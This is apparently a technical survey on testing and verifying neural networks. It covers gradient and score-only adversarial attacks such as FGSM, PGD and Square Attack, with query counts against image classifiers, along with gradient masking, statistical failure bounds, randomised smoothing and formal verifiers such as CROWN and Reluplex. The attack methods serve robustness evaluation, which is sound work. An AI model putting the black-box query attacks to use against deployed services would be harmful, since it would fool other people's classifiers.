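A search that uses the margin but not its derivatives can still succeed quickly. It raises one pixel by 0.1, keeps the change if the margin falls, and otherwise lowers that pixel instead. Each pixel takes one or two runs, and 400 pixels are enough.

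| Search | Network runs needed |
|---|---|
| Undirected sampling | more than 10⁴⁴ on average |
| One pixel at a time, using the margin | about 600 |
| Finite differences, then one step | 786 |
| Backpropagation, then one step | the equivalent of about 4 |

Doubling both the number of pixels and the margin would roughly square the first figure, roughly double the next two, and leave the last unchanged.

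FGSM finds the worst point in the box for a linear classifier, and it also works on many nonlinear networks. Using it with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. At the same radius, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%. A radius of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

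The same researchers tried using random changes instead of gradient steps in training. Training on FGSM images cut a digit network's error rate on those images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of up to the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Sutton and colleagues later got a similar result on CIFAR-10, where training with large random noise barely reduced susceptibility to gradient attacks and made the networks much less accurate.

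### Repeated steps

FGSM measures the slope only at the starting image, and the slope can change along the step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the simplest explanation of why FGSM works. ImageNet results also show a sign of this. FGSM's error rate there was around 63–69% for every ε from 2 to 32, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The largest box contains every failure in the smallest one and probably many more, so the single step must have missed many of them.

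Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π moves the image back inside the allowed region. The attack usually starts from a random point in that region. By the estimates above, ten steps take about as much computation as 20 to 50 ordinary runs of the network, whether the image has 784 values or 150,528. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

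### Searching with scores alone

Backpropagation needs the network's weights, so someone who can only submit images to a service and read the scores has to search without them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two common approaches. One estimates the gradient from the scores and takes PGD steps. The other makes random changes and keeps those that help. This is often called random search, but unlike undirected sampling, it uses every result to guide the search.

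ZOO, an early attack of the first kind, used finite differences and needed hundreds of thousands of queries per ImageNet picture. (A query is one run of the network.) Natural evolution strategies (NES) accept a rougher estimate. They pick k random directions v, measure the slope along each one, and average:

v × (J(x + δv) − J(x)) / δ

where δ is a small step. The estimate points only slightly towards the true gradient, with a component of about √(k/d) along it. For 100 directions on Inception v3 that is 0.02, which is still ten times what a single random direction typically achieves.

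An attack can succeed with only a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues gave FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of an image's values and random signs for the rest, and it still fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of the images. If all the derivatives were the same size, such a step would have about a fifth of the effect of one with every sign correct, while a step with wholly random signs would typically have less than 0.2%.

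Ilyas and colleagues also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator when nothing is known about the gradient in advance. Reducing the number of queries further therefore requires prior knowledge, and they found two sources of it. The gradient changes little between steps, so each estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, so the search can treat a square tile of pixels as a single value and work in far fewer directions. The table gives their results on Inception v3, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture.

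| Method | Average queries, on pictures where NES succeeded | Pictures with no failure found |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% |
| Reusing the last gradient | 1,214 | 11.6% |
| Reusing it and tiling | 703 | 4.6% |

The second kind of search can do better still. SimBA, one such attack, tries a step each way along one of a fixed set of perpendicular directions, much like the one-pixel search above. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead changes a randomly placed square of pixels. It shifts each colour channel in the square to one edge of the allowed range and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Each entry in the next table gives the average number of queries for a successful attack, then the share of pictures on which the attack failed. Bandits is the reuse-and-tiling method of Ilyas and colleagues, and SignHunter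 is another score-based attack.

| Attack, ε = 0.05 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

With a limit on Euclidean distance instead of a box, SimBA failed on 12.7% of the ResNet-50 pictures and Square Attack on 0.7%.

The type of random change greatly affects how many queries the search needs. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and changing each colour channel in a single direction across the whole square reduced it to 73. Even the slowest version found a failure for every picture, so feedback from the scores was enough for random search to succeed on a network with 150,528 inputs, even without grouping.

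Square Attack starts with random vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, chosen without using any scores. On VGG-16 the median number of queries was one, so the first random pattern changed the label for at least half of the pictures. The stripes require only 672 independent choices (224 columns with three colours each), compared with 150,528 if every pixel's colours were chosen separately. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because image networks are particularly sensitive to them, so the smaller number of choices is probably only part of the explanation. Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random changes per picture on the similar VGG19 network and found failures for only 1.4% of the susceptible pictures, even at ten times the measured distance to a failure. The two experiments allow changes of different sizes, so comparing them doesn't show precisely how much the stripes help.

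Some services return only a label, so the search gets no information about whether a change that leaves the label the same has helped. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores.

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) reports a more recent comparison. Its method fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far, uses a few queries to improve its estimate of the local gradient, and then moves in the direction with the most expected progress. The table gives the average number of queries before the first failure.

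| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation, which models the whole region | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| GIBO, an earlier gradient-estimating method | 981 | 1,613 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

Random search needed only about nine times as many queries as the best method, a far smaller ratio than those in the linear example. This is likely because the radii were large, and random changes of that size may cause failures fairly often. Suwandi and Yin didn't include exact gradients in the comparison.

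Search without derivatives is often good enough when a network has few inputs. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a sampling method that concentrates on promising parts of the input region, and tests it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. For one safety property, the method needed 36 samples on the easiest network and about 70,000 on the hardest one listed, where it still failed in 4 of 100 runs.

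### Searching for violations of other specifications

Gradient attacks look for a change of label, but many specifications concern something else. DroNet, a network that steers a drone from a 200 by 200 grey image, outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. A sensible rule is that if the probability is at most 0.1, the angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to convert such rules into robustness problems automatically:

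1. Negate the rule. A violation has a collision probability p of at most 0.1 and an angle a either above 5 or below −5.
2. Split it at the "or", which gives two separate problems.
3. Add a layer in front of the network that rescales the allowed input ranges to run from 0 to 1.
4. Add layers behind it that measure how far the output is from a violation. For angles above 5, this is essentially ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − a).
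5. Treat the result as a classifier with two labels, "no violation" when the sum is above zero and "violation" when it is zero.

If the network outputs p = 0.3 and a = 2, the sum is 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. A gradient attack can lower this sum step by step, and any input that changes the label violates the original rule. The conversion works for any specification made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and it can combine two networks to check whether they always agree. In a survey of 17 existing and new test sets, the conversion fully covered 16.

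The researchers then compared TensorFuzz with five gradient attacks on the converted problems, with a limit of one hour each. The attacks included FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but starts from the original input. PGD restarted from new random points until it found a violation or ran out of time, while the other gradient attacks ran once. The table shows the number of problems on which each method found a violation, and the combined total for the formal verifiers in the study.

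| Test set | Inputs | Problems | TensorFuzz | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 20 | 20 | fewer than 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DAVE (driving) | 30,000 | 100 | 0 | 69 | 74 | 73 | 33 |
| DroNet | 40,000 | 10 | fewer than 10 | fewer than 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The DAVE result is the clearest comparison of a fuzzer without gradients and a gradient attack. A single FGSM step found violations for 69 problems, while TensorFuzz found none. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, TensorFuzz did best of the six methods. Shriver and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the reversal, which fits the mathematics of random search. However, the networks and specifications also differed between the two benchmarks.

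The number of inputs can't be the only reason fuzzing weakens, since TensorFuzz found a violation for every MNIST problem despite the 784 inputs. Those specifications covered every possible image and required, for example, that two labels' scores always be closer to each other than to a third label's score. The networks had not been trained to obey such rules, so violations were probably common.

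Gradient search was also almost as fast on a larger network. The original DAVE network has eight times as many neurons as the reduced version in the same test set, but the falsifiers' median time to a violation rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. The verifiers found no violations in the larger network. They also found none in DroNet, but that result is less informative because they didn't support its structure. The conversion tool is still in use, for example in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025).

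### What "fuzzing" means in these results

Both random-search and gradient-search tools are called fuzzers. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter search without gradients, DeepXplore and DLFuzz use them, and Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer combines random mutations with gradient steps from FGSM and PGD.

How well fuzzing scales therefore depends on the kind of search it uses. DLFuzz's success on ImageNet classifiers is evidence that gradient search works with 150,528 inputs, but not that undirected mutation would. Likewise, TensorFuzz's failure on DAVE is no reason to expect DLFuzz to fail there. Search that uses scores but no derivatives belongs in neither group, because the computation it needs can grow moderately with the number of inputs, while the computation needed for undirected sampling grows exponentially.

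### Where gradient search fails

A gradient describes the loss only near the current input, so a search can stop at a local optimum, where every small step lowers the loss, even though a failure exists elsewhere. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by starting projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed inputs, but with very similar losses and no outliers. This suggests that one run is often nearly as good as another. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, and more restarts of the same method might never reach them.

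Gradients can also be useless. Suppose the two-pixel camera reported its margin rounded to the nearest 0.1. The derivative would be zero almost everywhere, and FGSM would leave the image unchanged. The failing corner would still exist, and the rounded margin would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 on the way to it, which a search with large enough steps would detect. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make a vulnerable network look robust because the attack fails.

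Andriushchenko and colleagues found a severe case in a digit-recognition network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes within a box. Andriushchenko's group tested it with changes limited by Euclidean distance instead. The table gives the share of digits that the network still labelled correctly after each attack.

| Euclidean limit | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack |
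|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

A tester who ran PGD once at a limit of 2.5 would have concluded that the network was robust on more than two thirds of the digits, when it was robust on at most 2.4%. But search without gradients isn't always better at exposing masking. SignHunter, which also uses only scores, left 94.9% of the digits correctly labelled at the same limit. These results support Shriver and colleagues' recommendation to run several kinds of attack.

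Clean logit pairing, a training method meant to make networks robust, looked effective for the same reason. The network still labelled 62.4% of MNIST digits correctly after one run of PGD, but only 4.1% after PGD with 10,000 restarts and 6.1% after a single run of Square Attack.

Testers now often run attacks without gradients to check whether a defence merely masks gradients. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that gradient attacks succeeded against its defended malware detector 31.2–37.2% of the time, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded 24.3% of the time after an average of 2,847 queries. The paper cites Square Attack's lower success rate as evidence that the defence doesn't merely mask gradients. This evidence is reasonable, but a stronger attack of either kind could still overturn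 it.

Discrete inputs such as words cause a different problem, because they can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. In their second experiment, Suwandi and Yin searched for the best of 5,014 prompts for a language model solving mathematics problems. They represented each prompt as a list of up to 768 numbers, searched that space, and replaced each proposed point with the nearest real prompt. Random search stalled early and did worse as the lists grew longer, while GRAPE did best at every length. However, rounding to the nearest prompt can undo a good step, and with only 5,014 candidates a tester could try them all.

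Testing a network with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network labelled more than 89% of digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, with ε = 0.3. By the time of the Square Attack paper, other gradient attacks had lowered this to 88.13%. Square Attack lowered it to 88.25%, using 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. Even for the digits that survived up to a million queries, a counterexample could still exist.

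## Statistical testing: what a run without failures can establish

A run without failures can limit how common failures are, provided that the tests are independent draws from a stated distribution.

### The 3/N rule

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that an input drawn from this distribution breaks the specification. Setting the chance that all N tests pass, (1 − p)^N, to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

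p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If the failure probability p were 3/N or higher, a run of N tests would hit a failure at least 95% of the time. After N passes without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. This limit is 0.03% after 10,000 passes and 0.0003% after a million. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 6.9/N.

An upper limit of three failures per million inputs can still allow many failures. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 2.6 million a day, so this limit would allow about eight failures a day.

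The input dimension doesn't appear in the formula, so a million passes give the same upper limit on p for two pixels as for 150,528 values. But the limit is little evidence of whether a counterexample exists. In the earlier flat-boundary example with 784 pixels, a random test fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵¹. A million passes would correctly put p below three in a million, even though a counterexample lies half as far from the image as every test point. Errors can be rare and still lie close to nearly every input. Gilmer and colleagues tested their two-spheres network on 20 million points without an error, which puts its error rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, yet gradient search found errors close to typical points.

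The limit also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. For example, a million passes with random pixel noise don't show how the network performs in fog.

Some tools estimate more than a pass rate. *SAVER* (2024) describes a toolbox that measures how far each sampled output lies inside or outside the allowed set. It can then calculate how much the set would have to grow to contain the output with the desired probability. One of the bounds it uses, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits the error in the whole estimated distribution of distances. Estimating every probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence requires about 1.8 million samples under this inequality, while 3,000 passes without a failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that p is below 0.001.

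### Residual risk in a fuzzing campaign

Coverage-guided fuzzing breaks the independence assumption because earlier results influence which inputs are tested later, so there is no single input distribution over which to define p. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of discovering a particular bug rises during the campaign, so an estimate based on early passes can understate the chance that the next test fails.

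Residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers a bug when the campaign has so far found none. Böhme's framework, which *STADS* (2018) sets out, estimates a ceiling for it with a method from ecology. It treats blocks of code as species and each test as a sample of them. A bug that nobody has seen is also a new species, so the chance of discovering anything new is at least as high as the chance of discovering a bug. The Good-Turing estimator approximates it as:

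(blocks that exactly one test has reached) / (number of tests)

If 10,000 tests have reached 12 blocks exactly once each, the estimate is 0.12%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets this as the approximate chance that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and no more resources finds a vulnerability that the tester missed.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the estimate can be far too high. One test that enters a rare branch may reach a thousand new blocks, and the formula counts them as a thousand separate discoveries. In the paper's illustration, a single test raises the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme count the tests that reach such blocks instead of the blocks themselves. The table shows one run on Freetype2, a font library. Its last column gives how many tests found something new when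 the fuzzer then ran the same number of tests again. A good estimate should be close to this number.

| Time | Blocks reached once | Lee and Böhme's count | Later tests that found something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

The new count predicts new coverage well, but bugs are much rarer than new coverage. On four programs with known crashes, the new count's average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good-Turing.

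For these experiments, Lee and Böhme turned off AFL++'s coverage guidance to keep the tests independent. With guidance on, one existing estimator gave values at least 100 times too low on every program. Two others, which make a separate estimate for each seed and average them, typically gave values 30 to 70 times too high. Overestimates waste computing time, while underestimates could lead a tester to stop too early.

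Neural networks pose a further problem, because a failure can occur without new coverage. The faulty two-pixel network mislabels 5% of images. Suppose 30 random images all pass, which happens about one time in five. By then the tests have probably reached both halves of each neuron's range more than once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. Lee and Böhme replace a count of zero with one, which raises the estimate to 3.3%, still below the true 5%. The 3/N rule ignores coverage and gives an upper limit of 10%, which is above the true rate.

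### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate failure probabilities that are too small for plain sampling, using adaptive multilevel splitting. The idea is to break one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

1. Draw N inputs from the distribution and compute the margin for each.
2. Find the margin that the worst 10% of them fall below, and make it the new threshold.
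3. Discard the rest and refill the set with copies of the worst 10%.
4. Move each copy many times at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin back above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares together.

Suppose the margins of random images in a box follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A failure is then five standard deviations from the mean. With perfect sampling, the chain would be:

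| Stage | Threshold | Share of this stage's inputs below it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.256 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 0 | 0.287 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves for each, as in Webb and colleagues' main experiment, each stage takes up to 10 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would take fewer runs for the probability in the table, if the aim were only to find one failure. But the number of runs splitting needs grows with the number of stages, which is the logarithm of 1/p. For a probability of 10⁻²⁰, splitting takes about 200 million runs, whereas plain sampling would take 10²⁰.

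Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled all 500 of its specifications and found 172 false. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion samples each. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

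They also ran splitting on image networks, the largest with about two million parameters. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. Plain sampling can't check the smallest probabilities, which are the ones splitting is meant to estimate. The CIFAR-10 network also needed more moves per stage than the MNIST one to reach the same accuracy, so the amount of computation still depends on the input dimension.

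If there are no failures, the threshold never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. Unlike 3/N, this minimum isn't a bound on p, because the random moves follow falling margins and can all end up in a part of the region without failures, missing a separate part that has them. Webb and colleagues also say the method may be unsuitable against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one counterexample, however rare.

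### Quantitative verification

Quantitative verification measures how many inputs break a specification, or what share of them do. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) did this for binarised networks, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*. They translated the network and the specification into a logical formula whose solutions are the failing inputs, then approximately counted its solutions.

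The counter adds random conditions, each removing about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If 30 are left after 20 halvings, the estimate is 30 × 2²⁰, or about 31 million. The user chooses the accuracy and confidence level, for instance within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence.

Thirty-one million failures make up about 2 × 10⁻²³ of all possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, so random tests would almost certainly miss them all. The counter can find them because it uses a logic solver, which looks for solutions directly. But the solver has to reason about the whole network, which limits the size of network it can handle.

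Other methods calculate bounds on the failure probability that are certain to hold for the stated distribution. In the two-pixel example, suppose all images in the box of radius 0.11 around (0.6, 0.4) are equally likely. If the box is divided into 121 equal squares, simple bounds prove that the network is right throughout 120 of them, so at most 1/121 of the box fails. When the remaining corner square is divided into four, one quarter fails entirely, one passes entirely, and two are mixed. The failure probability therefore lies between 1/484 and 3/484, and the true value is 2/484.

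Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute such a guaranteed range by searching for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, work on an approach that also allows for uncertainty about the input distribution. They note that its guaranteed bounds tend to be too cautious.

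### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from the network to get a guarantee for every input near an image. The smoothed classifier adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the best possible radius for Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the original network gives label c to a share q of all possible noisy copies of an image, with q above one half. The radius depends on how far that share can fall when someone changes the image by a Euclidean distance r.

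The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For a share q of the copies to lie on the correct side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(q) from the image, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations below which a share q of a bell curve lies. After the change, the boundary is r closer and the share is:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ)

This stays above one half, and c keeps its majority, as long as r is less than:

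R = σΦ⁻¹(q)

With σ = 0.25 and q = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, the same distance that Ford and colleagues' formula gives for the nearest failure of a network with a flat boundary. The original network may have much closer failures, as in their panda photograph example, but too few to change the vote.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the lower limit on q has to come from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence. If all the copies get the same label, the 6.9/N rule puts q above 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. This certificate doesn't require finding any failures, and the number of samples it needs for a given q is the same in any dimension. Sutton and colleagues object that in high dimensions, noise-based certification could require exponentially many samples to find even one failure of a highly susceptible image. That is a good objection to using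 noise to search for the original network's failures, but not to this certificate.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by putting a ready-made noise-removing network in front of a ready-made classifier.

These scores are for Euclidean distance and translate poorly into limits on each pixel. Changing all d values by ε moves an image by ε√d, so a radius of R allows every value to change by only R/√d. For R = 0.5, that is 2.3 brightness steps out of 255 on a CIFAR photograph, but only a third of a step on an ImageNet one. To cover eight steps on ImageNet, R would have to be 12.2. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

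Larger pictures can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. But changing the kind of noise doesn't remove the √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a wide class of noise applied independently to each value, the largest box that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

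Networks that label every pixel of a picture raise another difficulty because the chances of error for separate pixels add up, as Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the combined guarantee is worthless beyond 1,000 pixels, and a 256 by 512 picture has 131,072.

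### Conformal reachability in NNV and n2v

NNV and n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, normally compute a set that contains every output the network can produce for a region of inputs. For networks too large for that, both offer a statistical version based on conformal inference, a way of predicting the range of new values from past ones. NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup* and NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describe how it works:

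1. Draw inputs from a chosen distribution over the region and train a small network to imitate the large one on them.
2. Compute a guaranteed set of outputs for the small network.
3. Draw m fresh inputs and record the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on each, after rescaling.
4. Sort these errors and pick one near the top as the limit.
5. Enlarge the small network's output set by that limit, and check whether it overlaps the outputs that the specification forbids.

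*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) used 9,230 fresh inputs per specification. This gives at least 99.9% confidence that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the enlarged set.

The figure of 9,230 fresh inputs applies when the limit is set at the second-largest error among them. That limit is too low only if at most one of them falls in the 0.1% of inputs with the largest errors. On average about nine would, and the chance of one or none is 0.999⁹²³⁰ × (1 + 9.24), or just under 0.001.

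Tumlin and colleagues tried this method on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in pictures. They ran it on three of the network's 72 competition specifications, chosen at random, and got the result "holds" for each in 111 to 132 seconds. Three specifications are too few to show how often the method succeeds. "Holds" also means less here than in a proof, because up to 0.1% of the sampled distribution may still break the specification.

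For a single specification fixed in advance, plain testing gives the same guarantee with less work. By the 6.9/N rule, about 6,900 random tests that all pass give 99.9% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail. The conformal method has the advantage of producing a set of outputs, which a tester can check against further specifications without new samples or pass on to later stages of an analysis.

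The set tends to become too loose as the number of outputs grows, and it becomes looser still if the small network imitates the large one poorly. Hashemi and colleagues also found that computing the small network's output set ran out of time or memory when many input values could vary. They replaced the small network with a shape that needs no training, drawn around a sample of the large network's outputs.

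The table compares the four kinds of guarantee. It leaves out multilevel splitting, which gives an estimate without one.

| Method | What it establishes | Network | Inputs covered | Chance that the statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random tests | Failure probability below 3/N | original | draws from the stated distribution | at most 5% |
| Approximate counting | Number of failing inputs, within a chosen factor | original, if binarised | every input in a finite region | chosen by the user |
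| Randomised smoothing | Label doesn't change within distance R | smoothed | every input within R | at most 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' tests |
| Conformal reachability | At least 99.9% of outputs lie in a computed set | original | draws from the chosen distribution | at most 0.1% in NNV3 |

The scoring rules of the 2026 verification competition don't distinguish verdicts based on statistical evidence from proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a specification holds and loses 150 for an incorrect result. A tool can therefore gain points by reporting "holds" on statistical evidence, as long as other tools produce counterexamples in fewer than one in 16 of those cases.

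## Formal verification: how a computer proves that no failure exists

A formal verifier calculates bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a given region, then checks whether those bounds satisfy the specification. If they do, the network meets the specification for every input in the region, including those no test has tried. Unlike a statistical guarantee, this result doesn't depend on an input distribution or a confidence level.

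### A proof for a two-input network

Suppose the two-pixel camera has another network, which reports the brightness of the darker pixel so that the camera can warn of a covered lens:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ − h₂

If the right pixel is darker, h₂ is zero and y = x₂. If the left pixel is darker, y = x₂ − (x₂ − x₁) = x₁. The specification requires y to be above 0 whenever both pixels lie between 0.2 and 0.8. This holds because y never falls below 0.2 there, but a verifier has to derive that from the weights alone.

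Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to try. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give its rule for a layer Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u:

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ is the table of weights with the negative ones set to zero, and W⁻ is the table with the positive ones set to zero. Each weight is multiplied by whichever end of its input's range is worse.

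In the example, x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6, while h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The lower limit for y is therefore 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which doesn't prove the specification. No image produces this value, since h₁ is 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.2, and h₂ is 0.6 only when x₂ is 0.8. The limit is too low because interval arithmetic uses each neuron's range separately, even though both neurons depend on the same pixel.

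CROWN, a tighter method, keeps track of that dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that it can write the limits on the output as linear functions of the original inputs. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ is any slope from 0 to 1. For h₂ the upper line is (x₂ − x₁ + 0.6)/2. Since x₂ is always positive, h₁ is exactly x₂, and so:

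y ≥ x₂ − (x₂ − x₁ + 0.6)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.3

The right-hand side is lowest when both pixels are 0.2, where it equals −0.1. This is better than −0.4 but still not enough. A refinement, α-CROWN, uses gradient steps to find the best lower slope λ for each neuron. It doesn't help here, because this bound uses only the upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

To finish the proof, the verifier splits h₂ into its two cases:

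- If x₂ ≤ x₁, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₂, which is at least 0.2.
- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then h₂ = x₂ − x₁ and y = x₁, which is at least 0.2.

Every image in the region falls into one of these cases, so the specification holds for all of them.

| Method | Guaranteed lower limit on y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.4 | unknown |
| CROWN | −0.1 | unknown |
| CROWN with one ReLU split | 0.2 | proved |

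The gap between intervals and CROWN grows quickly with depth. In an experiment on splitting the work between two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in one digit classifier and by up to 792 in a deeper one.

### The main kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ mainly in how they represent the possible values inside the network and how they handle ReLUs that could be either on or off.

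Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To verify a network, the solver is given the network's equations and the negation of the specification, here y ≤ 0. If it proves that no values satisfy all of these conditions, there is no counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, to this task. Its solver treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs them one pair at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing the same pair five times.

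This delay saves a lot of work. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds, while two of the general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none within four hours. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, adds a continuous measure of how far all the ReLU pairs are from agreement, which it can reduce with gradient methods. NeuralSAT, another tool of this kind, records combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out so it never searches them again.

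Mixed-integer programming hands the same question to an optimiser that can handle both continuous and whole-number variables. It encodes a ReLU with input z between l and u, output h and a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ ua
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

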